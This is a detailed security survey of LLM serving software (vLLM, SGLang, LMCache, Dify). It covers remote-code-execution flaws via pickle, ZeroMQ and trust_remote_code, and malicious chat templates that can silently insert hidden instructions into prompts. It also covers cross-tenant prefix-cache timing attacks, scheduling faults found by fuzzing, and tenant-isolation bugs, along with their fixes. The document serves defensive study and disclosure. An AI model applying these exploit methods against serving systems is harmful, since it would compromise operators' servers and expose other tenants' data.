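Ferris wrote on 26 October 2026 that vLLM had fixed the flaw that week. The fix is probably older, because OSV's record for CVE-2026-73557, published on 13 August, lists version 0.25.0 and names 0.26.0 as the fix. If so, operators who kept up with releases were safe from the flaw more than two months before Ferris's article, while those who wait for security news before upgrading were exposed during that time.

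Another flaw of this kind involved Idefics3, a vision model from Hugging Face. A one-pixel image could shut down the whole server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), whose title refers to "ambiguous dimensions". Programs represent a colour image as a block of numbers with three dimensions: height, width and colour channels. Code that guesses which dimension is which from their sizes can get it wrong when the height and width are both 1, an error that tests with ordinary photographs would not reveal.

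Different ways of sending the same media also need separate code, so a limit in one place may be missing from another. NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count* describes this problem with videos that a client sends as a series of still frames inside the request. vLLM took at most 32 frames by default from ordinary video files but had no limit for these frame series, so one request with thousands of frames could use up the server's memory. Version 0.19.0 fixed this. Audio uploads had a limit, but NVD's *CVE-2026-55646 Detail* reports that vLLM 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 read the entire file into memory before checking whether it exceeded 25 MB.

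These flaws crash a server or exhaust its memory. They are less serious than the video chain but easier to introduce, because a programmer only has to forget one limit. Some don't require malformed input, since a huge image can still be valid. Even requests within every limit can slow a server for its other users.

Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running engines such as vLLM across many machines, restricts media input more broadly. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* says that a worker set up for media will not start unless the operator explicitly enables media input. vLLM's similar option covers only media that clients send as embeddings, while Dynamo's also covers links and files inside requests. Dynamo's option can't protect an operator who wants to serve a video model, because that operator has to enable media input.

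## Code that runs when a model loads or a cache is shared

Most published models consist of weights and settings, but some come with Python code that the engine has to run. A settings file can refer only to components that the engine's libraries already contain, so a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions can't describe it there. As Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, the researcher has to publish the code too, or every user would have to write it again. The study covered about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms. Hugging Face alone hosts about 2.1 million models, so most don't need custom code, but some well-known ones do, including the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1.

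Hugging Face's transformers library, which vLLM uses to read model repositories, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that controls whether a model's own code can run. If a user turns it on, the code runs with the same rights as any other program the user starts, and can read the user's files and keys. If it is off, the library should refuse to run the code, so an operator expects to be able to try a stranger's model without letting the stranger run programs on the server. Between December 2025 and March 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws that let a model's code run even with the setting off.

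### Three ways round one setting

A repository's settings file can contain an `auto_map` entry, which specifies the Python class for part of the model and the file that contains it. That file can be in a different repository. A function in transformers downloads the file, runs it and returns the class. The function doesn't check whether the user has allowed this, so any code that calls it has to check first.

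The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in the vLLM class that reads the settings of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron vision models. The vision part has its own settings, and if they included an `auto_map` entry, the class ran the code it pointed to without checking `trust_remote_code`. According to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose entry pointed to a second one containing the malicious code. A user who inspected the first repository would have found no suspicious Python. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, published on 1 December 2025, lists vLLM 0.11.1 as the fixed version.

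The second, CVE-2026-22807, was in the model registry, where vLLM chooses which of its model implementations to use. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the registry followed every `auto_map` entry in a model's settings, regardless of `trust_remote_code`. The code these entries pointed to ran while the server was starting, before it could receive a request. vLLM 0.14.0 fixed this in January.

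| | CVE-2025-66448 | CVE-2026-22807 | CVE-2026-27893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What vLLM is doing | Reading one model family's settings | Choosing an implementation for any model | Loading parts of two particular models |
| What goes wrong | No check of the user's setting | No check of the user's setting | vLLM replaces the user's setting with "true" |
| Fixed in | 0.11.1 | 0.14.0 | 0.18.0 |

The first fix left the second flaw in place because it repaired only one caller of the transformers function, not the function itself. The settings class called the function directly, while the registry called it through a small helper in another vLLM file. Even a check inside that helper would have protected only the registry.

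The third flaw would have been hard to find by searching for `auto_map` or the function's name, because the code for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5 set `trust_remote_code=True` directly in the calls that load certain components, presumably because the genuine models needed it. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes were in place and that these lines survived because they were on "different code paths". The advisory recommends passing on the user's setting, and stopping with a clear error if a component needs code that the user hasn't allowed. Rapid7 lists the same flaw under a second number, CVE-2026-4944, as an incomplete fix of the first two.

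The first and third flaws can also affect people who don't use Nemotron or Kimi models. A repository's settings file specifies its model's family, so an attacker can choose a family with a flaw.

For each of these attacks, the attacker has to publish a model and get an operator to load it, but doesn't need to connect to the server. Siddiq and colleagues describe three routes: uploading an altered copy of a popular model, taking over a trusted publisher's account, or tampering with a download or a cached copy. Blocking the server's internet access would have stopped vLLM from fetching the second repository in the first attack, but the registry flaw also worked with code in a local folder.

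Even when `trust_remote_code` works, it doesn't cover code in pickle files, which older model repositories use to store their weights. PyTorch's restricted loading mode should make these files safe to load, but in July 2026 CERT/CC reported that an SGLang function for replacing a model's weights could fall back to loading them with the restriction off (CVE-2026-15976).

### Chat templates

A chat model learns to recognise conversations in one format, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Formats differ between models, so publishers include a chat template, a small program in Jinja, a language that web developers use to fill in pages. A typical template loops through the messages and writes out each one with the right marker. A GGUF file stores the template as text in its metadata. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that engines load the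 template automatically and that anyone can change it with ordinary file-editing tools, without retraining the model.

Jinja templates can be dangerous because they can look up the properties of the Python objects they receive. These properties lead from an object to its class and on to other parts of the running program, including functions that execute system commands. Legitimate chat templates don't need to do this. Jinja has a sandbox that blocks access to the dangerous properties, but the programmer has to choose it over the ordinary version.

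llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, had a flaw of this kind in 2024 (CVE-2024-34359, nicknamed "Llama Drama"). Two years later Stuart Beck found the same mistake in SGLang. CERT/CC published it as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. The flaw was in the reranking function, which sorts documents by how relevant they are to a query and which rendered the model's template without the sandbox. If an operator loaded a GGUF file with a malicious template, the attacker's code ran when the next reranking request arrived.

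CERT/CC warned that servers exposing this function to untrusted networks were at the highest risk. Servers closed to those networks are still at risk, because the malicious part is in the model file and an ordinary request from an employee can trigger it. The flaw's score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that no user has to do anything, although an operator has to load the attacker's model. The second and third vLLM flaws also require an operator to do that, but they score 8.8.

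Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that SGLang's developers merged a patch on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. The patch switches to the sandboxed version of Jinja, as CERT/CC had recommended. CERT/CC got no reply from the maintainers, and its note, last updated two days before the merge, still lists no patch. An automated scanner might miss old installations, because MITRE's record identifies the affected software by a single code revision rather than a range of release numbers.

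A sandbox stops a template from taking over the server, but the template still writes the prompt. A malicious one can add instructions that neither the user nor the operator sees, so its source matters even on a patched server. (In Dify, users write Jinja templates of their own for workflows, which is a separate risk.)

### The same pickle code in one engine after another

The worker processes in a cluster also exchange data that can contain code. Many engines send it with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. Its Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it, which spares programmers from designing a message format. The engines below didn't verify who sent a message before unpickling it, so anyone who could connect to the socket, the program's connection point, could run code there.

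*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), an Oligo Security report, describes finding this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then searching other projects for it.

| Software | CVE | Developers' response, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of the sender (HMAC) |
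| Max (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | Not fixed |

Lumelsky thinks the flaw spread because developers copied each other's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server. This is good evidence of copying among those three projects, but the report doesn't show where Meta's or NVIDIA's code came from. The Hacker News (2025) calls the Meta flaw the root cause of the others, which seems to confuse the first flaw discovered with the source of the rest. `recv_pyobj` is so convenient that some developers may well have made the mistake independently.

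When projects copy vulnerable code, fixing it in one doesn't fix it in the others. vLLM had no fix for other projects to copy. Lumelsky lists the flaw as fixed, but according to SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025), it is in vLLM's old engine, which the developers chose not to repair.

Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers. The search matched ZeroMQ's standard greeting, which any program using the library sends, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable engines. Some of the flaws need unusual settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025), Modular's flaw exists only when the operator turns on an experimental KV cache feature.

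Publicity didn't end the problem. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) described the same combination in KTransformers, another inference engine, which listened on all network interfaces. A flaw in LMDeploy, an engine that can split one request's work between servers, shows how a check can come too late. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the program did check whether a message was of the expected type, but only after unpickling it:

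```
object = unpickle(message)
if object is not a cache request:
    reject it
```

By the second line, any code in the message has already run. LMDeploy 0.16.0 fixed this.

SGLang had several more such flaws in 2026. Orca Security traced one, CVE-2026-3059, to a ZeroMQ service that starts automatically with SGLang's image-generation server, so an operator could open a vulnerable socket without knowing it. CERT/CC later reported another unauthenticated socket in an optional backup feature (CVE-2026-14890). No patch was available at the time.

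### Repairs that keep pickle and repairs that remove it

SGLang's developers tried to make pickle safer with SafeUnpickler, a component that refuses to load objects on a list of dangerous ones. CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that the list was incomplete and that an attacker could bypass it (CVE-2026-15969). Permitting only the few types of object that two workers send each other is much easier to get right than forbidding every function in Python and its installed libraries that could do harm.

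This flaw was in a web function for loading LoRA adapters, so the attacker didn't need access to a cluster port. CVE-2026-7304 didn't require that access either. It is a flaw in an SGLang option that lets clients send their own code to adjust how the model chooses tokens. Antiproof, whose researchers assessed the flaw, notes that the option is off by default but that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. If an operator followed that advice, anyone who could request text from the model could run code on the server.

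NVIDIA kept pickle but used HMAC to authenticate messages. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who has taken over one worker presumably has it and can attack the other workers.

vLLM's developers expect operators to isolate the network, but this has sometimes been difficult. vLLM can use a system called Mooncake to share KV caches between machines. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* explains that the integration's sockets listened on every interface and that operators couldn't restrict them to a private network. In another cache-transfer component, operators could enter a private address, but PyTorch ignored it when opening the listening socket. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, according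 to OSV, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that forces the socket onto the private interface.

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that describe data and have no instruction for calling a function. This prevents both strangers and compromised workers from running code this way, unless someone puts pickle data inside the new format, as happened in LMCache.

### LMCache

If a company runs several vLLM servers, an employee's second question may go to a different server from the first, and that server would normally have to process the whole conversation again. LMCache avoids this by storing KV caches outside vLLM, where other servers can fetch them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache is a separate program that the vLLM workers reach through a ZeroMQ socket, on port 5555 by default.

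The messages are in MessagePack, the format that Modular had used to replace pickle. MessagePack lets developers define extra types, and LMCache's developers had defined one that contained a pickle. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the server unpickled this data while reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was. The socket had no authentication, so one message was enough to run code with the cache server's privileges, which were root in the official containers.

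Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2026-105192. It first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a month before Lumelsky's report warned about this same use of pickle. JFrog published the flaw on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. JFrog scored it at 9.8 for servers reachable from other machines and advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network.

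By default, LMCache's multiprocess server listens only on the local machine, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process doesn't open the port. But sharing a cache between machines requires an address that other machines can reach, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes made the server listen on every network interface. Anyone who copied the example let every machine that could reach the port run code as root. A firewall reduces the number of these machines, but an attacker who controls any that remain can still exploit the flaw.

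A patch came quickly. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as patched. That version no longer uses pickle and accepts only a fixed list of MessagePack types. The developers also changed the example deployments to listen locally and stopped running the containers as root. The message format changed, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

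The changes that OffSeq lists should stop a stranger who reaches a patched server's port from running code, but none of them adds a login, so the stranger may still be able to request cached data. In one of six reports filed on 6 October, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache let unauthenticated callers reach other tenants' data. The maintainers had confirmed none of the six reports when The Hacker News wrote about them the next day.

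## Requests that affect one another through shared caches and scheduling

LMCache's socket flaw let strangers run code on the machine that holds a company's shared cache. Users of one engine can also affect each other without running any code, because the engine queues and computes their requests together and reuses the results. A valid request can slow down someone else's, crash the server they share, or reveal what another user asked.

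### What requests share inside an engine

A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so an engine processes them in batches, one batch per step. In each step, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, gathers work from several users, and the engine runs the model once on the batch and sends out the new tokens. A request that is already producing an answer needs one token of work per step, but a new request first needs its whole prompt processed, which is called prefill. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) gives vLLM's default budget on an NVIDIA L40S GPU as 2,048 tokens per step. If 48 users are receiving answers, 2,000 tokens remain for new prompts, so a 3,000-token prompt takes two steps and the requests behind it wait.

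Requests also share the KV cache. vLLM stores it in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the hash covers the block's own tokens and all the text before them, because a token's keys and values depend on everything that precedes it. Two prompts can therefore share blocks only up to their first difference, even if all the text after it is identical. SGLang applies the same rule to individual tokens instead of blocks.

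With LoRA adapters, one copy of a model can serve several purposes. A law firm might run one adapter for contracts and another for court filings, and requests for both can be in the same batch. The engine has to track which adapters are loaded and apply the right one to each request. It also has to keep each adapter's cache separate, because the same text produces different keys and values under different adapters.

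An arithmetic error can break this separation. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes an integer overflow in vLLM's GPU code. To find a token's data, the code multiplied the token's place in the batch by the size of its entry. If the product overflowed, the code read another user's entry, and one user could receive all or part of another's result. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-bit number would overflow only at about 150,000 tokens in one step, so servers with ordinary settings were probably safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) scores the flaw at 5.3, and vLLM 0.27.0 fixes it.

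OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) covers a related flaw in vLLM's code for unpacking GGUF weights. The code reserved GPU memory for a whole tensor but filled only part of it. The rest still held old data, possibly from other users' requests, and the model then used that data in its calculations.

### A fuzzer that varies the timing

A test that sends one request and checks the answer won't find faults that depend on how requests overlap. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a fuzzer called GRIEF whose inputs are traces, or timed lists of events. For example, a trace might send request A at 0 milliseconds, send B at 5 and cancel A at 20. Every request in a trace is valid. GRIEF changes the times, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different traces. It monitors response times and cache use, and keeps the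 traces that put the server in an unusual state.

A wrong answer is harder to recognise than a crash, because an engine can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on which other requests are in the batch. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this small change can affect which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

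GRIEF reruns a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It then compares the log-probabilities (logarithms of the model's probabilities) that the second run gives to the two tokens. If the second run gives its own token a probability of 0.41 and the first run's token 0.39, the logarithms differ by only 0.05, so GRIEF dismisses the case as normal variation. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.0001, the gap is about 9.2, and rounding could hardly explain why the first run chose such an unlikely token.

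The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a very small model. Their abstract gives 15 vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and 2 received CVE numbers. The paper's table adds up to 13:

| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

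The number confirmed is 10 in both places, so the discrepancy concerns only unconfirmed findings.

### Wrong answers and a disputed CVE

Zhao and colleagues examined one fault of each type more closely, leaving out the details that would let others trigger them. To test the corrupted cache, they gave Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, school maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, beside an ordinary request, and beside a request that triggered the fault, with ten trials of each.

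In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model correctly answered 87 when it ran alone. When it ran alongside the trigger, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The answer was fluent, and the server reported no error. Another wrong answer was less clear. The model reached the right result, 20, but kept rechecking it until its output was cut off, and the scoring program took the last number it found, 40.

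The researchers then replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, either a repeated string or a long series of digits. Each affected problem produced the same wrong output as before. An attacker could therefore disturb someone's answer but not choose its content, and the experiment showed no sign of one user's text reaching another.

This fault is CVE-2026-7141, and its cause is disputed. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), describes it as use of uninitialised memory in vLLM up to version 0.19.0. An update of 25 August marks the entry as disputed and says the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It quotes a third party's suggestion that ordinary batching and rounding could cause the different answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the dispute in late October.

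The published examples give the rounding explanation some support. In the outfits problem, the two answers first differ in whether they say "times" or "multiplied by", which is the kind of near-tie that rounding could decide. Rounding also depends on the sizes of the requests in a batch, not their words, so it could explain why the trigger's text made no difference. Two findings count against this explanation. Answers stayed the same when an ordinary request ran alongside, though that request may have produced a batch of a different size. Also, according to Zhao and colleagues, the developers had reproduced all seven faults of this type.

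vLLM has a setting that is meant to make results independent of batching, and repeating the experiment with it on would help settle the matter. (Sun and Xiao write that vLLM 0.26 lacks the calculation routines this needs, so the setting may be incomplete.) Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* scores the flaw at 5.6 and lists information disclosure as a possible result, for which the experiment gives no evidence.

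### One slow client and one crash

In the slowdown test, eight clients sent requests to a vLLM server that was far from overloaded, and the median time to the first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, never more than one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. That is about 1,550 times the normal wait, although the paper elsewhere gives 1,361 times. Both figures understate the harm because they exclude the requests that received no token. When the ninth client stopped, the median fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

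The unusual request added work for the CPU, and the operating system kept interrupting the single loop that runs the engine for all users. The GPU was not the bottleneck and was sometimes idle. A fairer scheduler inside the engine would not have helped, because it can't make decisions while that loop is paused. Limiting simultaneous requests per client would not have helped either, because the attacker needed only one request.

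GRIEF found the third fault, a crash in SGLang, within about two minutes. The trace has 53 events and mixes requests for the plain model with requests for two LoRA adapters while the cache is under pressure. SGLang accepts each kind of request on its own, but in this combination the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters that were loaded, and an internal check shut down the server. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Shutting down may be better than answering with the wrong adapter, but it ends every user's request. The server kept working normally for a short time after the requests that caused the problem, so an operator reading the log would have trouble finding them.

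### How speed reveals what is in the cache

The prefix cache can leak information even when it works perfectly, because a prompt whose beginning is already in the cache gets a faster answer. Suppose a clinic's staff share a vLLM server and a standard letter. A doctor's prompt fills four blocks of 16 tokens. Blocks 1 and 2 are the standard opening, block 3 contains a patient's diagnosis, and block 4 is standard text again. A colleague who knows the letter but not the diagnosis sends three guesses:

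| Diagnosis guessed | Blocks already in the cache | Tokens left to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 and 2 | 32 |
| Diabetes (correct) | 1 to 4 | Almost none |
| Epilepsy | 1 and 2 | 32 |

Block 4 has the same text in every guess, but it matches only if block 3 does too. Sun and Xiao measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens on an L40S, so 32 tokens would save about 2 milliseconds, which is hard to detect over a network. If the standard text after the diagnosis were 1,000 tokens long, the correct guess would be much easier to detect. An attacker can test each guess only once, because the server caches wrong guesses too.

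*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) was the first study of this risk in multi-tenant servers. It used SGLang, which at the time gave priority to waiting requests with the longest cached prefix. The attacker could therefore observe the order of the responses instead of measuring small timing differences. A local language model proposed likely next tokens, and the response order showed which one matched the cached prompt. By repeating this, the attacker recovered the prompt one token at a time.

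On a server running Llama 2 13B, the attack recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template. It recovered the template in 98% of cases, and succeeded in 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge. The attacker used the same model as the server, which made good guesses easier. An attacker who knew the template could learn someone's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. Newer versions of SGLang serve requests in order of arrival by default, so the order no longer reveals whether a guess matches cached text, but matching requests are still processed faster.

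*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used that difference directly. In a simulation of its attack, the attacker recovered 91.5% of tokens, with about 119 queries for each. The paper suggests sharing the cache only in larger units, so that an attacker has to guess several tokens at once. vLLM's 16-token blocks already have this effect. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a block has about 10^72 possible values. But this doesn't help the clinic, where there are only a few plausible diagnoses and the attacker knows the rest of the block.

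vLLM's developers published their own advisory in May 2025, OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*. It measures how well response times separate cached from uncached prompts on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One matching token gave 0.571, which is barely better than guessing, and eight gave 0.99. The test used blocks of two tokens, much smaller than the default. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) scores the flaw at only 2.6.

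The advisory lists version 0.9.0 as fixed, but the fix appears to have been an optional setting that separates users' caches. vLLM still shares the cache by default, and Sun and Xiao's attack in November 2026 worked on version 0.26, which a vulnerability scanner would report as safe from this flaw.

### Reading the hit from other requests

Sun and Xiao show that delaying the answer to a cached prompt until it looks like an uncached one does not hide the cache hit. The cached prompt needs less processing, which leaves more room in the engine's next steps, so the requests queued behind it finish sooner. With a 1,024-token match, all 16 queued requests finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore test a guess by sending it along with some unrelated requests and timing only the unrelated ones.

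The researchers measured success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. Perfect detection scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one vLLM server as background load. At up to half the server's capacity, a single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three quarters of capacity, the score was between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because the server had already removed the victim's text from its cache. With four servers and 1,024-token texts, the score was 0.60 to 0.71.

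The attack tests whether a particular text is in the cache and can't reconstruct an unknown one. It is less useful when the attacker has many candidates, because even a low false-positive rate can then produce many false positives. The researchers estimate that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, but this lower bound falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is. The attack works well with few candidates. In a test on a question-answering system that searches documents, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question correctly identified which of four passages the system had retrieved for it in 85% to 97% of cases.

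### What defences cost in speed

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the earlier attacks to one cause: the cache's labels depend only on the text, not on who sent it. The remedy is to add a salt, a value that differs for each tenant, to the label of the first block. Each label depends on the one before, so the later labels change too, and two tenants' blocks never match. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, and commercial providers generally limit cache sharing to one organisation, workspace or account.

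Separate caches prevent tenants from reusing each other's work, as *Mirage* (2026) notes. If 200 tenants use the same 1,024-token system prompt, the server must process it 200 times instead of once. At 68 milliseconds each, this takes 13.6 seconds of GPU time instead of 0.07, and the server must repeat the work whenever the caches empty. Each tenant still gets fast answers to its own repeated prompts.

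Sun and Xiao compared this with ways of keeping one shared cache:

| Defence | Cost | What an attacker can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Make cached answers look uncached | Those answers are no faster | Nearly everything, from other requests (score 0.96 to 0.99) |
| Small random delays, varying by about 20 ms | Slightly slower answers | Nearly everything under load (above 0.98) |
| Random delays long enough to cut the score to 0.1 | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer on average | A little |
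| Share only text judged harmless | Less reuse, and a classifier to maintain | Whether someone used the shared text |

The last defence is weaker than it looks because the fact that someone's question retrieved a public document can be private, even if the document contains nothing private. The CacheSolidarity system allows the first match between users, then marks the shared block to restrict later matches. The marks affected later responses, and researchers could read the marks with a score of 0.97 to 0.98.

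They also prove that no way of hiding the timing can avoid this trade-off. If Bob's answer comes sooner because Alice sent the same text, Bob can learn from the speed that somebody sent it. A server could skip the cached work but hold every answer until it would have been ready without the match. This leaks nothing in principle, but only the provider benefits, mainly by using less electricity. The provider also can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a match. On a busy server, these margins could use up the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurate the estimates are.

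Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. The engine often can't identify these groups. If a company's Dify installation sends every tenant's requests to vLLM with the same key, vLLM can't distinguish the tenants, and only Dify can supply a different salt for each one. Dify also has to keep the tenants' stored data separate, and its checks for this have had flaws.

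Salts don't address the scheduling faults that GRIEF found. Tenants with separate caches still share batches and the program loop that drives the engine, so one client could still stall the rest or crash the server. Giving each tenant a separate engine would prevent that, but each engine needs its own copy of the weights. For the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, that takes another 35 GB of GPU memory per tenant.

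## Dify: missing tenant checks, path traversal and server-side requests

To keep its tenants' stored data separate, Dify has to check that the caller's tenant owns whatever the caller requests. In *DifyTap*, Shani and Zaban (2026) described four Dify flaws they had found for the security company Zafran. Three of them crossed the boundary between customers on Dify's public cloud.

### Who uses Dify and what its parts do

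Dify has two kinds of user. Console users build chatbots and workflows, upload documents for these apps to search, and enter the keys for model providers. Clients chat with the finished apps, some of which are open to the public.

Requests from both go to the API service, the Python program that performs most of Dify's functions. It keeps uploaded files in a file store and their details, including each file's identifier, in the database. It hands two jobs to other programs. The plugin daemon installs and runs plugins, which connect Dify to model providers and to services such as Slack. The code sandbox runs the Python or JavaScript that console users put in their workflows. The daemon relies on the API service to decide who may do what, and accepts the tenant identifier that the API service puts in the address of each request.

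Many companies share these programs on Dify's cloud, and anyone can sign up for a free console account, so anyone can exploit a flaw that requires one. A company that installs Dify itself usually has one tenant on one server. A flaw there can't expose another company's data, and an outsider first needs an account or a public app. The data may be more sensitive, though, because companies connect their own customer records and internal documents to such installations. If several departments have separate workspaces on one installation, a flaw could expose one department's data to another.

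### Reading other people's conversations and files

The most serious of the four flaws, CVE-2026-41947, involves tracing. Developers monitor AI apps with tracing services such as LangSmith and Opik, which record each step's duration and token use, along with the full text of every message and response. A console user connects an app to one of these services by entering account details, and Dify then sends the app's traces there.

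The API service checked that the caller had a console account, but not that the app belonged to the caller's tenant. An attacker could therefore connect their own tracing account to someone else's app and receive every later conversation. The attacker needed the app's internal identifier, but Dify sends it to every client that opens the app, so any public app was a possible target.

This is an ordinary web bug, a missing authorization check, but tracing makes the result worse. It copies conversations to an outside company, so an attacker who changes one setting gets a continuous feed of them, and the outgoing traffic looks like normal monitoring. Version 1.14.2 adds the tenant check. Its release notes, reproduced in SourceForge's *v1.14.2* (2026), don't mention cleaning up settings that someone had already changed, so operators should also check where each app sends its traces.

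CVE-2026-41949 is a missing ownership check in Dify's document preview, a feature that doesn't involve a language model. Console users can upload documents for a chatbot to search and preview the first 3,000 characters of each. The preview function took a file's identifier and checked that the file was a document, but not who owned it, so any console user could preview any tenant's document.

The attacker needs the file's identifier. If Dify generates identifiers at random, each has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, too many to guess. But identifiers leak through browser histories, caches and other flaws. Dify's normal file links guard against such leaks by carrying a cryptographic signature and expiring after five minutes by default. The preview function had neither protection. An attacker who could read the database, which contains the identifiers but not the files, could use the preview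 function to read the start of every document.

CVE-2026-41950 lets a user read files uploaded by others in the same tenant. For example, if an employee sends a doctor's note to the company's HR chatbot, a colleague who learns the file's identifier can attach it to a new message and ask the chatbot to repeat its contents. The API service checked that the file belonged to the tenant, but not that it belonged to the person attaching it.

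This flaw does depend on an LLM feature, or at least on a workflow that reads attachments, because the app turns the file into an answer. The model works as intended, since it receives the note as part of the colleague's message and is meant to discuss attachments with whoever sent them. Instructing it to keep documents confidential would be unreliable because it has no way to determine whose file it has. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41950* (2026) lists versions before 1.14.0 as affected and confirms that the attacker could read the whole file. A single-company installation is as exposed as the cloud service.

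### Path traversal into the plugin daemon

To display a plugin's icon, the API service takes a tenant's identifier and a file name from the browser's request, joins them into an internal address and forwards the request to the plugin daemon. It did not check the file name for `../` sequences, and enough of them let a request leave the tenant's area and reach other functions of the daemon. The function for deleting plugin-installation tasks likewise did not check the task identifier.

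In CVE-2026-41948, the API service failed to check that a value was a plain name rather than a path. The icon function also required no login and let the caller choose the tenant. Because the tenant is part of the internal address, someone who controls the address can also act as another tenant. The bug is not specific to language models and could occur in any program that builds internal addresses from user input.

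In practice the attacker could do little with it. The icon route returned the daemon's reply but couldn't send data or parameters with the request. The deletion route could make the daemon act, but the attacker didn't see the reply. Most of the daemon's functions need more than either route offered, and Shani and Zaban mainly reached performance data meant for debugging. They still call it a fundamental architectural flaw, because the next function developers add to the daemon might be both reachable and dangerous.

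### How one flaw scored both 7.7 and 9.4

The scores for CVE-2026-41948 changed with one judgement, whether the attack is difficult:

| Attack complexity | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Low | 9.4 | 9.3 |

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41948* (2026) recorded a score of 7.7 on 19 May, and VulnCheck's *Dify v1.14.1 Path Traversal via Plugin Daemon Internal API Access* lists 9.2. The official record, MITRE's *Dify v1.14.1 Path Traversal via Plugin Daemon Internal API Access* (2026), now has the two higher scores. It was last updated on 22 June, the day Zafran's article came out, so the article probably prompted the change.

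"Low" is a better rating than "high", which presumably reflected the need to know the victim tenant's identifier. Shani and Zaban point out that this identifier is easy to learn, for example by uploading a file to one of the tenant's apps. Reaching the debugging data doesn't seem to require a victim.

The impact ratings are more doubtful. All four scores are based on an attacker being able to seriously harm both confidentiality and integrity. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification, analysts should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and so far the only such outcome is access to some performance data.

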